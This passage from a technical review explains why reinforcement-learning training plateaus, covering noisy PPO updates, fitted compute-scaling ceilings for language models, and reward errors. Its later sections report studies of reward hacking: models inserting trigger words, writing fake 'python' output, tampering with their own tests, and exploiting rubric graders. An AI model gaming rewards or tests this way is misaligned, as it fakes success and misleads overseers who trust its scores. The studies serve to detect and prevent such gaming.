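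Vastola and Rajan also multiply the learning rate by the number of steps, $M$. Without this adjustment, the time to reach the target would no longer be independent of episode length and would grow in proportion to $M$. Their contrast between the two kinds of sparsity would still hold, because linear growth is much slower than exponential growth. With sampled gradients, a higher learning rate would also amplify the noise.

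Each step in the model has its own parameters, so learning at one step can't interfere with learning at another. The agent also chooses its velocities without reacting to what happens along the way, so an early mistake never puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Vastola and Rajan acknowledge both simplifications and don't claim that their result holds in every environment.

The two kinds of sparsity are also harder to separate in many real tasks. In the pursuit model, only the sum of the movements determines whether the agent hits the target, so dividing the same movement into more steps doesn't make success rarer. But with the 20-press lock from the previous section, each additional press halves the chance of opening it at random, so a longer sequence makes the reward both later and exponentially rarer.

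## Ceilings set by the training algorithm

Gradient noise, as in the button example, can slow an agent's learning and also make its performance level off. The level it reaches depends on how large and how noisy the agent's updates are. Changing the training algorithm can raise this level while the reward function stays the same.

### PPO as noisy optimisation

Beukman and colleagues explain some PPO plateaus by treating PPO's outer loop as an optimiser. Each round of the loop, in which the agent collects a batch of data and updates its policy, is one step. The step size is how far the policy moves in that round, and the noise is the gap between what looks good in the batch and what raises the expected return.

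They compare PPO to an optimiser looking for the bottom of a bowl in 50 dimensions, where the height is the squared distance from the bottom. At each step, the optimiser moves downhill by the gradient times a step size $\alpha$, but the gradient contains random noise with a typical length of 3. The optimiser approaches the bottom and then hovers around it, at a typical distance of

$$D=\frac{3}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

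The table applies this formula to the three step sizes that Beukman and colleagues used.

| Step size | Distance left after one step, ignoring noise | Distance at which the optimiser settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 0.003 | 99.4% | 0.08 |

With the first two step sizes, the optimiser approaches the bottom equally fast, but the largest leaves it nine times farther away because it keeps jumping across the bowl. With the smallest, it would eventually get closest, but after 300 steps it still has about 16% of the original distance to cover. Averaging four times as many samples per step halves the noise, and therefore the distance from the bottom at which the optimiser settles.

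PPO behaved much like this in Beukman and colleagues' experiment with 512 simulated robot bodies. They set the step size through regularisation, which here means pressure on the policy to stay close to an earlier version of itself. Ordinary PPO compares the policy with the version that collected the data, but they used a moving average of past versions and could choose how old those versions were on average. An older average restricts changes to the policy more.

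With an average age of 8 updates, the success rate levelled off early. With 4,096, the agent learned too slowly to finish within a billion steps. An average age of 256 avoided both problems. The policy that levelled off early was still changing a lot from round to round, and its gradients were large, whereas they would have been small in a flat region of the reward. Beukman and colleagues conclude that the policy was moving around a good solution without settling on it.

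### Restarting a stalled agent

The best evidence for this explanation is that a stalled agent resumed learning when it was reloaded with a higher average age. It had stalled with an average age of 16, and after the age was raised to 256, it eventually did as well as agents trained with 256 from the start. The opposite change made a good agent's performance fall to the lower plateau. The level therefore depended on the current setting and hardly at all on the agent's history, so this kind of restart is a useful diagnostic test.

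Adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of the small steps in PPO's inner loop, couldn't make up for weak regularisation. When regularisation was weak, making more passes over each batch of data made the reward plateau sooner.

The best setting also depended on the length of the run. Across training budgets from 100 million to 10 billion steps, longer runs needed more data for the same amount of change in the policy. A setting that performs best in a short test may therefore stall in a long run.

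### What changed with a million environments

Running more simulators in parallel gives PPO more data for each update, which reduces noise, but the policy also changes less for a given amount of experience. The designer also has to decide how to divide the extra data into minibatches, the portions PPO uses for individual gradient steps.

Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and using more minibatches. They tested this on five robotics tasks with 24,576 simulators. Earlier researchers had raised the minibatch size for these tasks from 16,384 to 98,304. When Beukman and colleagues changed it back to 16,384 and left everything else the same, returns were clearly higher.

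The paper's largest experiment used Kinetix, a simulator that generates a wide variety of two-dimensional physics tasks. With the standard 2,048 environments, the agent stopped improving after about five billion steps and later got worse. With just over one million environments, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. The gain was largest on the most complex tasks, while 65,536 environments seemed to be enough for the simplest.

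The million-environment run departed slightly from the paper's recipe, because following it exactly would have left the hardware underused. The table compares the settings for the two runs.

| Setting | Standard run | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel environments | 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| Steps per environment in each round | 256 | 256 |
| Passes over each batch | 8 | 8 |
| Clipping limit | 20% | 20% |
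| Minibatches per pass | 32 | 1,024 |
| Steps in each minibatch | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Candidate tasks in each search | 12,288 | About 4 million |
| Tasks kept for training | 1,024 | 8,192 |

The last two rows matter because the training method searches for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and a wider search might find better ones. Beukman and colleagues tested this with 8,192 environments and found that searching more tasks and keeping more of them did not prevent the plateau. Stronger regularisation delayed it, as their explanation predicts. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth could avoid the plateau, which it did not do in the robot experiment, but it made training impractically slow.

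More environments also put more kinds of task into each batch, so the reduction in noise may not explain the whole gain. All of these experiments used dense rewards, and the explanation may not apply to tasks where success is rare. The benefit of a larger batch can also depend on the reward's design, as it does in driving.

### Networks that become worse at learning

Loss of plasticity during training can also create a ceiling. A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning from new data than a fresh network, for example because many of its units have stopped responding to their inputs. Primacy bias is a related problem in which an agent overfits its early experience, which comes from a poor policy, and then has trouble learning from later experience. A common remedy is to reset part of the network and let it relearn.

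Neither problem can be the main cause of the plateau with the 512 robot bodies, since the stalled network resumed learning without a reset. The Kinetix result is less clear, because the extra environments may also have helped by reducing loss of plasticity. Beukman and colleagues cite a study of robot manipulation in which training on more tasks had this effect.

The primacy bias that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues describe in language models is slightly different, because it comes from the starting model's features and doesn't require gradual damage during training. None of these experiments measures how often loss of plasticity or primacy bias causes plateaus in general, and the restart result is a reason to test for either one before assuming it.

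### Estimating a ceiling from a curve

If the algorithm helps set the ceiling, then comparing two algorithms means estimating where each would end up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each run:

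$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. The model has made half of its eventual gain when $C=C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes start from the same model, with $R_0=0.2$. Recipe one has $A=0.5$, $B=2$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=1{,}000$. Recipe two has $A=0.6$, $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=3{,}000$.

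| GPU-hours | Recipe one | Recipe two |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 3,000 | 0.470 | 0.400 |
| 8,530 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| 30,000 | 0.500 | 0.564 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.588 |

Recipe two is very slightly ahead at first, recipe one leads from about 470 to 8,530 GPU-hours, and recipe two stays ahead after that. A team that stopped both runs at 3,000 GPU-hours would see recipe one leading by seven points and choose it, even though it has the lower ceiling.

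### Choices that moved the ceiling

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. The software that generates a model's answers differs from the software that updates the model, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which makes it sensitive to small errors. When Khatri and colleagues switched to 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

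The size of this effect depended on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Removing the 32-bit arithmetic changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error, although a larger model still benefited from it. Similarly, their preferred loss function (the formula that turns advantages into updates) raised the original recipe's ceiling a lot, but switching ScaleRL back to the old loss function barely lowered its ceiling.

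Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues undid mainly affected speed, including how to average the loss over tokens and answers, how to normalise advantages, and whether to drop groups whose answers all get the same reward. They also put the choice of training problems in this category. But in their earlier, shorter tests, dropping those groups and skipping problems that the model had mastered both seemed to raise the ceiling. A choice may matter less once other choices have fixed the same weakness.

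Three other changes did raise ScaleRL's fitted ceiling.

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Length limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches made the model take more than four times as long to reach the halfway point, so both would have looked like mistakes in a short test. The result for batch size fits Beukman and colleagues' account of noisy updates. Greater exploration is a less likely explanation, because the runs with small and large batches had almost the same entropy at each training step.

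With one common loss function, loosening the clipping limit raised the fitted ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Beukman and colleagues also found that performance was worse at both extremes, but they attributed the poor results with strict limits to slow learning. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in short runs, because a slow run that ends early looks much like a run with a low ceiling.

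### Runs that end before the curve flattens

A sigmoid shows its ceiling clearly only once it starts to flatten. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that most of their runs ended too early for this. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used GRPO to teach them chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise. Because their data barely constrained $A$, they used a log-linear law instead:

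$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Every tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the pass rate. The law has no ceiling, but a pass rate can't exceed 1, so the law must fail eventually. It can still fit well until the curve bends, because a short stretch of a sigmoid is close to a straight line when compute is on a log scale.

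The invented example below shows that the early part of a run gives little information about its ceiling. It compares recipe two with another sigmoid that starts at the same point but has a ceiling of 1.0 ($B=0.857$, $C_{\text{mid}}=9{,}680$).

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.6 | Ceiling of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2,000 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| 100,000 | 0.588 | 0.905 |

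From 300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they are more than 30 points apart.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths and another on a mixture of maths and coding. Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and the log-linear law were often nearly indistinguishable, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run flattened and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores.

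Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies, both laws are good approximations over a limited range. A close fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence for either law. They say that most runs with limited compute never reach the flat part of the sigmoid, which seems plausible given the cost, but they offer no survey to support it.

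### How pretraining affects the ceiling

During pretraining, which comes before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the tokens encode moves, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next move in human games it hasn't seen.

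One study ran reinforcement learning from 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher pass rates after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and pass rate had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute considered and 0.99 at the largest. These correlations use values from fitted log-linear curves, which smooth out some of the noise in the actual scores. Models that had seen more pretraining data also tended to improve faster during reinforcement learning.

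Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to give usable estimates of the ceiling. Ten of them used the same reward and reinforcement learning algorithm, but their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. A linear fit to pretraining loss explained 90% of this variation. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the ceiling was weaker, at −0.73, so pretraining loss may be more useful for separating good starting models from bad ones than for ordering similar ones.

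Changes in the model's choices suggest a reason. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had been rare, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. A better-pretrained model probably starts with fewer wrong moves that have a high probability. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they examined these changes in only one 50-million-parameter model.

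They found a similar pattern in maths, using a 1-billion-parameter model that they pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to chess. But the formula may not transfer to much larger models. When they fitted it without the 680-million-parameter models and predicted those models' scores, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out one of the smaller sizes.

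### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

The best test of a fitted curve is whether it predicts results from later in the same run. Khatri and colleagues applied this test to a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half and gave a ceiling of 0.645. The estimate stayed at 0.645 when they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, and rose only to 0.655 when they fitted the whole run.

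The choice of curve mattered much more. A power law, $R=A-D/C^B$ with a fitted constant $D$, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000. The sigmoid becomes a power law at large amounts of compute, so the two curves disagreed because they fit the earlier part of the run differently.

Khatri and colleagues estimated their margin of error of 0.02 by repeating the ScaleRL run three times. It covers random differences between runs, but not the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong curve, and it may be too small for less stable recipes. The original recipe, with its ceiling of 0.52, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Their fits normally ignore the first 1,500, which leaves only about 2,000 GPU-hours of useful data. The higher precision clearly improved training, but the exact size of the rise in the ceiling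 is uncertain.

Outside language models, the score itself may be hard to extrapolate. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The average return did not follow a predictable curve, because the size of a game's rewards doesn't track learning smoothly. They had more success with Elo, the rating system for chess players. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher return on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. Ratings from small runs predicted those from runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

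Elo ratings compare agents but don't show how close an agent is to the best attainable score. The overall trend in Craftax was smooth, but the best model size for a given amount of compute did not always increase as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference and argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. If an agent learns its skills one at a time, with a plateau before each, a sigmoid fitted during one of those plateaus will put the ceiling far too low.

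A fitted ceiling is therefore a reasonable forecast when the curve has clearly started to bend, the estimate barely changes as new data comes in, and the curve has correctly predicted later results. Even then, it applies only to one training setup and one set of test problems. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Even a real ceiling for one setup is weak evidence about the reward function, because the larger model's fitted ceiling was ten points above ScaleRL's usual 0.61 with the same right-or-wrong reward.

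## Reward errors and reward hacking

An agent can also stop improving because its reward is wrong. In some runs, the training reward keeps rising while the task metric stalls or falls. In others, the agent finds an easy way to earn full reward. Soon nearly all its answers get the same score, so learning stops even if the answers are bad.

### Planted errors in an answer checker

A checker can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). If it makes these mistakes at random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

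$$J=(1-\text{false negative rate})-\text{false positive rate}$$

A checker that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, so a correct answer earns half a point more on average than a wrong one. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mostly slow learning if $J$ is positive, but training stagnates if $J$ is zero and makes the model worse if $J$ is negative.

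Real checkers often make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, which a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the correct answers, so they could track true accuracy while the models learned from the faulty checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

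| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
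| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. This fits the Qwen results well, but OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The runs were too short to show whether OLMo would have caught up.

Systematic rejections also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. But a model can't learn to avoid rejection if the checker rejects every answer to some type of question.

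Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, which left little difference in reward to learn from. The gains before the plateau may also be partly superficial, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of the problems when sampled less randomly.

Models rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly, so they reached a plateau well above their starting accuracy. Accuracy collapsed in models rewarded for the other trigger word, "python", which wrote Python-like code they couldn't run and made up its output.

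### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

To explain this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, compared with −1 for a trigger that appears only in the wrong answers.

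They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
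| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied good answers spread along with them and led to plateaus. If a phrase accompanied bad answers, the outcome depended on how often the model used it. The model used "let me verify" too rarely for the false rewards to outweigh the true ones, so it stopped using the phrase. "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

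The checker's initial error rate doesn't reliably predict how its errors will affect training. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the models did worse, probably because the checker pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, Qwen and OLMo didn't exploit the error.

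The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error did no harm. The same model collapsed under most near-miss rules, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

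### Errors in real checkers

Natural errors can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on basic programming problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set (about 105 per problem). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems than the model trained on the larger set.

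The share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The tests rewarded errors the model was already making, and it apparently never learned to exploit the tests deliberately. Longer training or a more capable model might change this.

Models do learn to exploit other checkers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies coding tasks in which a model can tamper with its own tests. In two of the models that learned to cheat, true performance stopped rising when the cheating began, and in two others it fell. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a run judged by a language model, where 94% of the outputs eventually consisted of only the words "Thought Process:".

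Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded, like Egashira and colleagues, that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. However, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when a checker randomly flipped 30% of its verdicts, even though $J$ was still 0.4, so random errors aren't always mild.

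Training reward and task performance can also diverge gradually. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei et al. (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a weaker language model grading each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. The training reward rose sharply, while scores from three stronger judges soon levelled off. Early in training, all three judges rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a more accurate grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

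Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, which falls when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The dots stand for rates of change. For example, if the checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but accepted correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total.

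Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone, however detailed, can't reveal this. The checker's verdicts would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so someone has to check a sample of those answers independently.

A gap between training reward and test performance can occur even when the checker is correct. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that regularly discards most of each parameter update. Ordinary GRPO reached a much higher training reward but was only marginally more accurate on test problems. Ye and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training problems.

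### Over-optimising a learned reward

Reward models make errors too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against one for too long. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored those policies.

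The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, a measure of how much their outputs differ. The gold score gained through reinforcement learning was approximately

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and the whole gain is gone by about 148.

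Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. A penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping, making the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given distance from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar decline, fit by the same formula, in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

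Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM=1{,}000$), a KL divergence above 7.6 can't raise this limit. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it by only 38%. The model assumes that rewards for different responses are independent and normally distributed, but the predicted dependence on data fitted experiments with real language models well.

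### Whether more capable agents hack more

A more capable agent may find loopholes that a weaker one misses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, mainly by varying the size of the agent's network. In five cases the true reward fell, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

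In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The goal was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the average commute also got longer because the stopped car never reached its destination.

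Later results on model size are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports a size threshold, finding that hacking became visible in a coding environment only from about 7 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised about equally. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less hacking in larger models, though a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward still hacked at a rate of 11.9%.

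These findings are compatible if capability helps an agent both find loopholes and do the task properly. A stronger coding agent has less need to cheat on a problem it can solve, whereas the car in the motorway example could always raise average speed by not moving.

### A geometric account of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming for it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it often holds for agents too. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less because of discounting. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat sides, because the environment limits what an agent can do.

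As a simplified example, suppose a chatbot's answers vary only in how many facts and disclaimers they contain, with at most 10 facts and 40 disclaimers. The proxy reward gives 1 point per fact and 2 per disclaimer, but users gain 3 points of value from each fact and lose 1 from each disclaimer. Starting from an empty answer, the fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to add two disclaimers for every fact.

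| Stage | Facts | Disclaimers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No facts left to add | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Maximum proxy reward | 10 | 40 | 90 | −10 |

Both rewards rise at first because the angle between them, treated as vectors, is 82°, less than a right angle. When the chatbot runs out of facts, it has reached a side of the shape and can only move along it by adding disclaimers. This raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If users gained 1 point from each disclaimer instead, the angle would be 45° and both rewards would rise throughout.

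This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below $\lVert R\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector. Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is 2.24, and the gain per unit falls from 2.24 to 2 when the facts run out. With $\theta=82°$ the threshold is 2.21, so training stops at that point. With $\theta=45°$ it is 1.58, so training continues.

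Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial problems, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the allowed angle.

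A reader commenting on a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the worst real cases involve proxies that fail completely in new circumstances. For example, a bounty on dead snakes worked until people began farming snakes. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can look similar in the situations an agent usually encounters and still be far apart by the paper's measure. A designer who judged the angle from ordinary behaviour would set $\theta$ too low, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

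### Whether complex rewards have more loopholes

An agent can satisfy any term in a reward in an unintended way, as with the car that waited at green lights to collect speed points. Terms with several parts are also hard to check. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, 36% of the wrongly credited criteria required several things, and the answer supplied only some of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds that many criteria, such as "well-organized", are generic and repeat across prompts, so a policy can learn to exploit them. It proposes grading each prompt's answers on a random subset of the criteria.

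On the other hand, a reward with fewer terms leaves more unspecified. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that ignores some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad. Pan and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Getting the weights wrong lowered the true reward in only one of four cases, whereas leaving out a goal or measuring it differently did so in three of four. A ninth reward, which measured traffic on only part of the road, also lowered the true reward. But the examples were few and hand-picked, and even the flawed rewards usually had several terms.

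A long reward function can have gaps too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which, even with an accurate grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include, so the model learned to write longer answers that made more claims. Those answers were less accurate and less concise.

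None of these studies varied only the number of terms, so they don't show whether complexity itself makes hacking more likely. A designer can sometimes close a loophole without adding terms. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether their output classified those examples correctly. The models learned to list the classifications without finding a rule. This shortcut disappeared when the checker also required the output to work on logically equivalent versions of the task, although the reward was still a single judgement of right or wrong.

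## What changing the reward function can and cannot do in theory

If an algorithm always found the best policy for its reward, a designer would have no reason to train on anything except the reward that measures what they want. Call that reward $R$, and let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under it. By definition, no policy beats $\pi^*_R$, the best policy for $R$, so training on another reward $R'$ can at most tie:

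$$J_R(\pi^*_{R'})\le J_R(\pi^*_R)$$

Real algorithms are not perfect optimisers. If $L(R')$ is the policy that a particular algorithm reaches by training on $R'$ for a fixed time, it is quite possible that

$$J_R(L(R'))>J_R(L(R))$$

In Mei and colleagues' three-action example, cutting the second-best action's reward from 0.9 to 0 stops the policy from settling on that action.

A complex reward can also be wrong, in that the policy that maximises it does badly on the task metric. Suppose a car earns 650 points by waiting through green lights and 880 by driving well. A perfect optimiser would drive well, so a car that stays at the lights has a learning problem. If driving well earned only 600 points, a perfect optimiser would wait too. A better algorithm would then make the driving worse, and only a different reward would help.

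### Adding a reward without changing the best policy

Extra rewards for progress can backfire. A simulated cyclist that earned points for moving towards its goal once learned to ride in circles, collecting the points again on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation is, and adds

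$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the episode goes on, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that starting point changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

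Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the agent starts two steps from a goal worth 1 point, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The first step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of $0.9\times(-1)+2=1.1$ and the second earns 1, for a discounted total of $1.1+0.9\times1=2$. An agent that instead steps forward and back forever earns shaping rewards of 1.1 and −0.8 in turn, and its discounted total is also $(1.1-0.9\times0.8)/(1-0.81)=2$.

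| Agent | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With a plain bonus of 1 per approaching step |
|---|---|---|---|
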